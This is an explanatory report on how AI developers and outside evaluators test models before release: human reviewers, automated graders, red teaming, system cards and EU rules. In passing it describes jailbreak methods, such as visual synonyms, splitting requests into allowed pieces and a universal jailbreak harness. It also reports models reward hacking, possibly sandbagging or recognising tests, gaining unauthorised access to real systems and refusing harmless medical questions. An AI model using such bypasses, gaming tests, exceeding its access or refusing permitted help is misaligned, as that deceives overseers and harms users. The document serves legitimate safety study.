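# Human review in AI safety testing before release: procedures, detection and coverage

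## What a pre-release safety test is and what its human reviewers do

AI developers test a new model for harmful behaviour before releasing it to the public. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. The same program may also explain how to make a poison, deepen a person's despair, or delete files that nobody asked it to touch. In a safety evaluation, testers measure how often a model does such things by giving it a set of inputs and judging the outputs by a written rule. The developer usually reports the results in a system card, a document published around the time of release.

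Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that test results inform its decisions on whether a model is ready for release, what the next round of training should address and which safeguards to add. A safeguard is a filter, monitor or refusal behaviour meant to prevent harmful use. When Anthropic calls a model safer than the one before, it means the model scored better on tests that people built. Programs now do most of the scoring, but people also check it. A reviewer is a person who judges a model's outputs or checks someone else's judgement of them. An automated grader is a program, usually another language model with written instructions, that judges outputs in a person's place.

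### The model and the system around it

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no consistent distinction between a model and a system. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters, which are the numbers set by training, together with the architecture that arranges them. The system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, compares the model to an engine and the system to the finished product, with its document search, filters and tools. The same fault can have different effects in a model and in a system. A model that invents a historical fact may invent a refund policy when it is part of a customer-service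 chatbot, and an agent, a system that acts through tools with little supervision, may pay out the wrong refund.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the same trained parameters in two settings. Anthropic sent plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and measured the share of answers that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% through the bare programming interface. It was 99.53% on the claude.ai website, because the model there also receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Harmful answers fell from about one in 19 to about one in 213.

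The ranking of the models also changed. Fable 5.1 did worst of the five Claude models tested through the bare interface, but on the website it came second of four, 0.01 percentage points behind the leader. A tester who looked only at the website would have learned little about what another company gets when it builds a product on the bare interface. Even the website figure leaves out part of the system, because Anthropic ran these tests without the live monitoring it uses in production.

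Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court also distinguished between an underlying model and the components developers had added to it. The court found that the developers of an application called AlienChat had produced obscene material, and it blamed the added components rather than the model.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A test of capability measures whether a model can state a dangerous fact, such as the lethal dose of a common painkiller. A test of propensity measures whether it gives the dose to someone who asks in ordinary words. Testers can also check whether a determined person can get the dose past the safeguards by disguising the request and trying many times.

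In a capability test the testers want the best performance the model can produce, and the effort they put into drawing it out is elicitation. They may use a version without safeguards, and they build a good harness: the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model works. The LessWrong essay *AI as systems not just models* expresses the published score of a model m as a maximum:

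φ_reported(m) ≈ max φ(s), over all systems s in S(m)

Here S(m) is the set of all systems that anyone could build on the model, and φ(s) is the score of one of them. Testers try only some of these systems, so the best score they find cannot exceed the best in the whole set. A capability score is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an upper bound on what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise warns that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

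Propensity needs its own tests, and Anthropic uses the term "safety eval" only for these. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures four tendencies, including risk aversion and the tendency to speak beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities but different tendencies performed differently, in predictable ways. To test agents' propensities, testers have to stage a situation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models a simulated job as a research assistant in an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, since a model that can may behave differently in each. Nearly all these tests observe behaviour, because researchers do not yet understand the inside of a model well enough to judge its safety that way, as *Questionnaire Responses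 Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues.

Tests of safeguards rely on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully to find faults before others do. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a reviewer or grader counts as successful. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 200 questions, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful information on two questions, a success rate of 1% that applies only to that attacker and those questions. A large competition cited in the Singapore Consensus produced more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use.

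### One request, from prompt to retest

The following case is fictional, and a real test has more stages. A tester is preparing questions about medicines for a general-purpose chatbot. She writes a message from a worried son whose father takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has forgotten it for three days. The son asks how many tablets his father should take tonight to catch up. Too much warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

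The model's answer starts well, with advice to ring the father's doctor. It then adds that people in this position commonly take a double dose for three nights.

Under the testers' harmfulness criterion, the written rule for which outputs count as harmful, an answer is harmful if it recommends an unsafe dose and does not send the person to a professional. The automated grader checks several thousand answers overnight. It marks this one harmless because it includes advice to ring the doctor, and that grade is correct under the rule as written.

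The next morning, a reviewer reads a random sample of the answers that passed. This one bothers her, but she has no medical training, so she sends it to a pharmacist. He calls it dangerous because the right dose depends on a blood test, and a frightened son late at night may well act on the number and put off the phone call until the next day. The head of the test agrees, deletes the second half of the criterion and reruns the grader on every earlier answer, since others may have passed for the same reason.

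The testers record the finding with the exact prompt, the full answer, the model version, the system prompt, the original grade and the reason for overturning it. Language models answer differently from one run to the next, so the testers also send the same prompt 100 times, and 12 of the answers are dangerous.

The developer could retrain the model, add a filter or change the system prompt. It chooses the quickest option and adds an instruction to the system prompt not to give catch-up schedules for high-risk medicines. Anthropic did something similar with an earlier model, Mythos 5, whose answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. The company fixed most of the problem by updating its website's system prompt and postponed changes to training until later releases. Such a fix doesn't help customers who use the model without that prompt.

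In the retest, the original message produces no dangerous answer in 100 attempts. The testers vary the wording, the drug and the language. They also send similar but harmless questions, such as what to do after forgetting that morning's hay-fever tablet. The new instruction causes the model to decline to answer these nine times in 100. The developer narrows the instruction, and the testers start the retest again.

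Fable 5.1 gave a real answer with a similar structure. It declined to name the injection dose the user asked for, then described in detail how to make an injection safer.

The warfarin case involves only text, and no patient takes a tablet. *AI safety evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from contextual tests, which measure what people do with a model or how it affects a wider system. Output tests use a harmful answer as a proxy for harm to a person, and how good that proxy is is a separate question.

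### The human roles, and which of them programs have taken over

The fictional case involves seven kinds of work. In a small team one person may do several of them.

| Role | Work in the warfarin case | Automation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | Drafts the rule on unsafe doses, later closes its gap | Slight |
| Attacking the system | Invents the son's message and its variations | Large |
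| Labelling outputs | Marks each answer harmful or harmless | Large, with human checks |
| Judging as a subject expert | Knows that the dose depends on a blood test | Slight |
| Reading transcripts | Reads the full record to see where an answer went wrong | Partial |
| Settling disagreements | Decides between the grader and the pharmacist | Slight |
| Deciding on release | Weighs this finding against all the others | Left to people |

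Labelling is the most automated part of the work. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's own models grade the answers in its safety evaluations because of the volume, and human review serves as an additional check. Singapore AISI considers human evaluation the most reliable kind but notes that it does not scale easily. It also warns that a language model used as a judge can be inconsistent from run to run and may share the biases of the system under test. The risk of shared bias arose in one of the hacking tests for Fable 5.1, where the model under test also judged whether an attack had used the intended flaw, though experts had audited a set of cases for validating such a judge.

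Programs also do much of the attacking. Anthropic uses a language model without safeguards to play the role of a human red teamer. The model gets 400 calls to the target, is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated methods tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that did not work, and describes a training method meant to correct this.

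Experts are harder to replace. OpenAI said in the same article that as models grow more capable, people need more knowledge to judge whether an output is risky. Before any grading starts, Anthropic has specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health test its usage policy on difficult prompts, because that policy is the basis for the grading criteria.

One red-teaming exercise on Fable 5.1 shows how much reading transcripts can matter. A transcript is the full record of a test conversation or task, including any tool use and visible reasoning. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working cyberattacks, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Review of the transcripts showed that in one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which the policy permits. In the other ten, the red teamers had split the job into pieces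 that were each allowed. Six of those sessions produced no working attack, and four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic therefore reports no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. The four would probably count as breaks under a criterion that included help given in innocent-looking pieces, so the result depends as much on how the criterion was written as on the transcript review.

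### False alarms, misses and needless refusals

A grader can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the grader flags 60, 40 of them correctly. It has missed ten harmful answers and raised 20 false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that it detects, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags, is 20 out of 950, or about 2%, but 20 of its 60 flags, a third, are wrong.

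That last proportion gets worse as the harm gets rarer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model assessed its own conversations with users and flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful (an assumed figure), a million conversations would yield 780 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones. Each assessment also includes a priority score for human review, which makes sense given how many flags could be false. The 78% is measured against the stronger classifier's judgments, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

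Reviewers who read only the flagged cases can clear false alarms but will not find faulty answers that passed. Somebody found the warfarin answer only by reading answers that had passed. Anthropic deliberately grades answers to harmful requests cautiously so that it sees more kinds of failure, and it accepts that many of the answers it flagged for Fable 5.1 actively discouraged drug use. Cautious grading does not help when no situation in the test would bring out the fault. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and it added tests for the behaviour.

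A model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests, but it would fail the son in the example, whose father has gone three days without protection against clots and who may guess at a dose if he gets no help. Anthropic therefore also sends requests on sensitive subjects that deserve an answer, in the same 16 areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the bare interface and 0.34% on the website. The gain in harmless answers is far larger as a percentage, but legitimate requests are far more common than harmful ones. With 100 legitimate requests for every harmful one (again an assumed figure), moving from the bare interface to the website would prevent about five harmful answers for every 34 needless refusals it caused. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful those five answers would have been. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose to err on the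 side of blocking and expects its filters to stop some harmless work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra also reports both kinds of error, with improvement on each.

### From 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI engaged outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, people did most of the work by hand. By late 2024 the company was turning testers' findings into automated tests that it could repeat on later models, and was training one model to attack another. As models began to act through tools, testers had to judge actions as well as answers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding-agent tasks, replayed old jailbreaks (tricks that get round safeguards) and ran its newest automated attackers against the model. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from use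 inside the company. Outside evaluators had mostly assessed capabilities and looked for loopholes that the companies had missed, but in the autumn some gained closer access to the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access like that of employees. OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessors from four organisations, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the arrangement narrow. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and at least one of the four must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

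## Published procedures: from test plan to release decision

Outsiders know about these tests mostly from what developers publish about their own work. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the early steps in detail, from the test plan to the first automated tests. It explains how OpenAI recruited outside experts to attack its models, from DALL·E 2 in 2022 to the reasoning model o1 in 2024. The paper's account ends in November 2024, before the shift to agents and automated attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published guidance on steps that the paper covers only briefly.

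### Threats and testers

A test starts with a threat model, a structured guess about what could go wrong. Ahmad and colleagues pair each area of testing with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In the warfarin case, the risk is bleeding, the person at risk is the father, and the danger comes from a model that answers too readily. Nobody intends harm. If the threat were a relative who wanted to poison the father, the testers would need other prompts and probably other safeguards. In its November 2026 guide, Anthropic similarly distinguishes users who ask for something harmful from users who ask for something harmless that carries a high risk of accidental harm. Its example of the second is also a question about a drug dose.

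OpenAI's staff usually draft the first list of threats, because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities are likely to have improved. They also consider where earlier models broke the company's policies and how people will probably use the new one. The outside testers then add to the list. The sample list in the 2024 paper includes biology, hacking, election campaigns, legal advice and purchases that a model makes by itself. The questions for medicine include whether the model has become more overconfident and whether it invents more citations. If neither the staff nor the outside testers think of a harm, they will test for it only by chance.

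OpenAI chooses testers according to the threats a model may pose. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and social bias. Within a group of testers, the company may also vary profession, education, age, gender, location and language. It can hire individuals, academic groups or specialist firms, or hold a public contest with prizes. An internal team often tests first to find out where outsiders should look, and it may work alone if legal or commercial secrecy prevents the company from using outsiders.

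Ahmad and colleagues also describe the risks of using human testers. Testers have to think like attackers and read harmful material, which can harm them psychologically, so the paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. A tester who finds a new jailbreak has information that criminals would want. Testers with their own research or business interests also see the product before their rivals do.

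### Four levels of access

The model changes while people test it. After the first round of training on text, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, a stage called post-training. The developer then builds filters and monitors around the model. Ahmad and colleagues compare four points in this process at which testers can join.

| Version the testers get | Advantages | Disadvantages |
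|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Shows early abilities in time to guide the first post-training | Hard to use and less helpful, so it may understate what the model can do; needs separate engineering work; unlike the released product in safety |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Tests refusals, and abilities that post-training adds | Still unlike the released product in safety |
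| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Also tests some of the filters | May lack the enforcement of policies and the response to misuse that come with the live product |
| After release | Tests everything that users meet, including connected tools | Findings arrive when the public already has the model |

Early testing leaves the developer time to fix problems, but the next version may make the findings obsolete. Closer to release, testers see a version more like the final product but have less time to get anything changed. Only the last row of the table covers the complete system.

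A model that has learnt to follow instructions but doesn't refuse is a better subject for a capability test than the version in the first row. Without post-training, that version is clumsy, and testers may underestimate how dangerous the model can be.

The version tested also limits what a developer can claim from the results. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, warns against testing the bare API to measure a risk in a consumer chatbot, or testing a chatbot to measure a risk in a coding tool.

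### Instructions, interfaces and records

Before they begin, testers receive a description of the model or product, its known weaknesses and safeguards, the areas to concentrate on and directions for recording what they find. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish two styles of instruction. Testers looking for unknown risks get open instructions and a lot of freedom, while for a known threat the company may specify the subjects, the imagined attacker and the form of the results. The choice presumably affects what testers find, but measuring the effect takes a controlled experiment.

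The interface also affects how testers work. A tester can use the programming interface to send thousands of prompts by script, or use the consumer product to see what an ordinary user would see. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers to one prompt side by side, with set questions underneath. Testers can explore freely in a chat window, while a labelling screen takes them all through the same tasks and produces tidier data.

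A typical record contains either the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, the kind of harm, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and the tester's reasons for choosing that level. Testers can easily leave out these reasons, which are hard to reconstruct later. Two testers may both write "medium", one because the harm is mild and the other because it is grave but unlikely. The developer should respond differently to these two findings.

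Ahmad and colleagues expected such records to need more detail as conversations grew longer and models began to call other systems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* attributes the difficulty to the way an agent works over many turns, changes its surroundings and adapts to what it finds. If an agent deletes a file in step 12 and reports success in step 40, the reviewer can learn almost nothing from its final message and needs the transcript.

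### From findings to repeatable tests

After a red-teaming campaign, the developer must decide which of the collected examples are faults. OpenAI staff first ask whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which nobody had requested. Voice imitation can help fraudsters, but this was also an ordinary product fault, because the assistant was supposed to use only its preset voices. OpenAI added protections and built a test that detects departures from the preset voice. Human testers were valuable here because nobody would have written an automated test for a fault they hadn't imagined. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that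 testers and the company do not always agree on what is acceptable, and the company's teams make the decision.

The next step is to turn a few findings into a test that can run on every later model. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3, in which a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. Testers had found ways to get misleading pictures, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. For selected topics, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. A GPT-4-based classifier then checked whether the language model refused each bad request or rewrote it sufficiently. The test could run quickly and cheaply because it judged the rewritten text before any image was generated.

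GPT-4 both wrote prompts and graded results in this test. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance is stricter about graders. It advises researchers to compare an automated grader's verdicts with labels from human experts and report how often they agree. Researchers should also read a sample of transcripts by hand and consider using a grader different from the models under test, since Anthropic lists models grading themselves or related models as a common fault. Clinicians and other specialists should help with the design, especially of borderline cases. If a judgement has several parts, Anthropic advises scoring each part separately as pass or fail. For the warfarin criterion, separate scores for "gives an unsafe dose" and "sends the person to a professional" would have recorded the unsafe dose even when the response also referred the person to a professional.

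As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex, multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simple, single-turn tests. It also recommends including several levels of severity and varying the items across regions and languages, which leaves few items for each combination. With three levels and seven languages, for example, 1,000 items come to about 48 per combination, and 100 items to fewer than five. A test of the recommended size can therefore give a fair overall score but very little information about severe cases in a particular language, such as Hindi.

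### Matching the test to the claim

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks what AI safety tests measure and which claims those measurements support. A biologist by training, she learnt in graduate school to ask the same of every scientific paper. She gives the example of a treatment that is supposed to suppress the production of a protein. The evidence is that treated cells contain less of the protein, but this could also be because they break it down faster.

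OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) similarly says that outside evaluators should state which of three kinds of claim a test supports. The distinction matters more for agents than for chatbots, because whether an agent shows an ability at all can depend on the harness. A model may finish a task in a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler harness.

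Evaluators testing whether a model can do something dangerous should use the strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score is a lower bound on what the models can do. Even a low success rate may not be reassuring. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $10 (hypothetical figures), a working attack costs about $500 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

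To compare models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use one harness or a small set chosen in advance. METR does this when it measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and retested models. A uniform harness may still be unfair to a model that needs a feature the harness lacks. For example, GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier material so that the model kept the important parts during long tasks.

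To support a claim about safeguards, testers need to simulate a realistic attacker. The UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that defeated the safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the pattern across turns, even after a block. Tests with only single prompts would have supported a claim of resistance only to single prompts. OpenAI also warns that a test exaggerates the danger if its budget is far larger than the assumed attacker's.

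The playbook deliberately leaves out tests of propensity, or what a model tends to do, on the grounds that nobody yet understands well enough how the harness affects such tests. This is a large omission, because the warfarin case and most tests for misaligned behaviour concern propensity. Anthropic's two guides cover propensity, but mainly in conversations. There is still little published advice on testing an agent's tendencies over a task of several hours.

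### Five ways to get a wrong score

OpenAI lists five hazards that evaluators should look for whenever they run a test. One is reward hacking, in which the model gets credit through a shortcut. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of its successes came from shortcuts. Excluding these lowered the estimate by more than half, to about six hours, which made the model look less capable and so, on this measure, less dangerous. The lower estimate also depends on where the reviewers drew the line between a shortcut and a clever solution, which is why OpenAI wants reports to say which successes the evaluators disqualified and why.

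Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. A model that declines a hacking task scores zero on it, even if it could have done the task easily. Readers who don't know how many zeros were refusals can't tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to do the tasks.

Contamination occurs when the questions or answers were in a model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks, and used private ones for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of a test called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. These results show whether a prediction was right, so no grader has to judge it.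 However, the test depends on scientists willing to share unpublished work, and 21 results is a small sample.

Some test problems are broken because a file is missing, the wording is ambiguous, or the official answer is wrong. These flaws usually lower the model's score, but a careless setup can also raise it by leaving the answer where the model can find it.

The last hazard is sandbagging, when a model performs badly on purpose. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. Apollo also reviewed the model's written reasoning and found at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, against none in the comparison condition. The scores are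 encouraging, but the reasoning makes it harder to tell whether the model had no tendency to underperform or had noticed what the test was for.

Of the five hazards, reward hacking and sandbagging are the hardest to detect from a final score, because the answers look like ordinary successes and failures. To find them, evaluators need access to the transcript and preferably to the model's reasoning. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have had such access in its evaluations since GPT-5.

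### Fixes, retests and the decision

If testers find a fault early enough, the developer can repair it before release. Testers of an early DALL·E system used visual synonyms, which are descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, to get sexually explicit pictures past its defences. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

If a developer repairs a model using the same prompts that exposed the fault, passing a retest on those prompts is weak evidence, because the model may have learned to handle only them. The tester needs new wordings and ideally new attackers. A pass also goes out of date because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, developers keep changing their models after release. This is the main argument for tests that can be rerun at little cost, whether the prompts come from red teamers or from replayed conversations with real users.

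Automated attackers have made retesting cheaper since 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the company's whole bug bounty programme, in which hundreds of outsiders earn rewards for breaking the safeguards. A program that did so could attack again after every fix. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged this itself, by comparing the new system with the bounties it had run on its biological filters between April and September.

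The 2024 paper offers little guidance on the release decision. Its four steps end with creating evaluations, and it states that red teaming needs to be combined with "externally specified thresholds". Developers now mostly set their own thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties levels of dangerous ability to required protections, and OpenAI has a comparable scheme with levels called High and Critical.

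OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests according to the company's scheme. One group assesses the High level, another assesses the Critical level, and a third is labelled "additional informational assessments". The labels show which results were meant to count towards the rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the card rates both versions of the model, Astra and Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI launched both on 17 November, so a Critical rating does not by itself stop a release. The company then has to decide what protections to release the model with. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model calls tools, and reported that this took significant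 computing power.

A developer needs an argument to reach a verdict from test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. Test results support some of the claims, while others rest on experience with earlier models or on judgements about whether the company has thought of the right threats. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment.

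### Claude Fable 5.2, risk by risk

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields have to apply to use it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long commentary on the system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's main results on biological risk and disputes one of the decisions in it. The card for the previous version, 5.1, was published ten weeks earlier and gives verdicts on the same areas.

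**Biological weapons.** Teams had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and submit reports for graders to score. The best report came from a team of phage experts, but no report produced with this or any earlier model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the phage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

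Fifteen eight-hour working days are 120 hours, and the teams did the work in 16. But much of the time saved was on reports that the graders thought would not work. According to the card, the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at telling which ideas are new and which technical details matter. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns functionally replacing the experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of new weapons. Feasibility therefore seems the more relevant score, and it supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model remains below the threshold.

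There are two reasons to be careful with it. The time savings are estimates by graders and participants, who had to imagine working without the model. The teams also reported significant operational problems with the product and its tools. By the standards of OpenAI's playbook, that would be a weakness in elicitation, since teams without those problems might have done better. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because a threshold described in words leaves a lot to the judgment of the people who apply it, and they apply it after seeing the results.

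**Automated AI research.** Another threshold concerns how much the model speeds up AI development. For version 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model remained well below its human researchers and that progress inside the company was in line with existing trends. METR's outside tests supported this. For 5.2, Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and the card includes a section on METR's findings. Mowshowitz thinks the threshold should have been triggered, because METR had estimated a few days before his post that AI was making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. The dispute is about how large an acceleration the threshold requires, so more testing would not settle it. By the time of its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic had revised both this threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

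**Misalignment.** Anthropic looks for signs that the model pursues aims of its own or gets round its restrictions. The sections that Mowshowitz discusses cover an automated audit of behaviour, attempts to escape from a closed test environment, impossible tasks that tempt the model to cheat, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Programs run the audit. People are involved through the institute's work and through pilot use, in which the model does real jobs before release. The risk rating stayed at "low". It had been "very low" until the summer, when Anthropic raised it because its models had misbehaved during hacking tests, which were not testing for misalignment.

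On Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests, version 5.1 matched or exceeded its predecessor, Mythos 5, and it beat Opus 5 on almost all the tests the card reports. Many of these tests use real software, such as the Firefox browser. Because of the higher scores, the company widened the safety margin in Fable's filters, but it also let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had not allowed. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Version 5.2 is still divided into Fable and Mythos, so in practice the cybersecurity and biology tests determine who may use which abilities.

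The tests for harmful requests and misuse of agents are the ones that resemble the warfarin case. They cover the subjects in Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and political and social bias, and mostly use automated graders that people check. The results for 5.1 were mixed compared with those for Mythos 5, and Anthropic released 5.1 anyway. The 5.2 card also includes tests of whether the model would help run a deceptive influence campaign and whether it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file.

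### Missing from the documents

A system card contains only the tests that the developer chose to report, so readers cannot tell from the card whether an omitted test was run. Ahmad and colleagues write that developers might disclose the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced decisions. The developer selects these examples, and one that alarmed a tester but influenced no decision would not qualify.

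Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, because it is commercially sensitive. Both are reasonable grounds, but readers cannot check how often each applies.

The role of human review is especially hard to see. OpenAI's list of what an evaluation report should contain includes the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for the five hazards. The budget covers the model's turns, tokens, retries, time and money, but the list doesn't include how many people reviewed the transcripts, what they knew about the subject or how long they had. If two reviewers split 600 transcripts over three eight-hour days, a developer could truthfully write that people had reviewed every transcript, though each got less than five minutes. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance goes further on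 one point, listing missing figures on agreement between reviewers as a common fault.

These documents also do not show who disagreed. In the warfarin case, the head of the test sided with the pharmacist. If she had sided with the grader, the answer would still have counted as a pass and the published score would have been slightly better. A system card gives the company's decision and its reasons, but may not mention a reviewer who thought the model was not ready.

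The terms of an outside review limit how much it can help. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's team received its closer access. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. If Anthropic had used the veto, the public might not have known about the review.

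## Laws and agreements: required tests and outside evaluators

Most outside reviews of AI models in 2026 happen because the developer agreed to them. Anthropic let METR review its risk report, and the government institutes that test models in Britain and the United States also need the companies' consent. The European Union and China require developers to test before release. California mainly requires them to publish what they have done, and the US Congress has not yet passed a law on the subject.

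### Europe: a binding duty and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act calls the most advanced models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate each model and to attack it to find faults, which the Act calls adversarial testing, but a provider may do all the testing itself.

A code of practice from July 2025 provides the details. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with models in this category. The code is voluntary, according to the drafting leaders' statement introducing the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

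Signatories to the code commit to assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they also evaluate it throughout its life, normally with state-of-the-art methods. The code goes beyond the Act by requiring qualified outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises two exceptions. A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a model already proven comparably safe, or if it cannot find suitable ones after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a loophole, since a company that starts looking late or offers poor terms is less likely to find anyone.

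Under the code, outside evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code does not specify how much access is adequate for a given test, so a company and its evaluators can disagree.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

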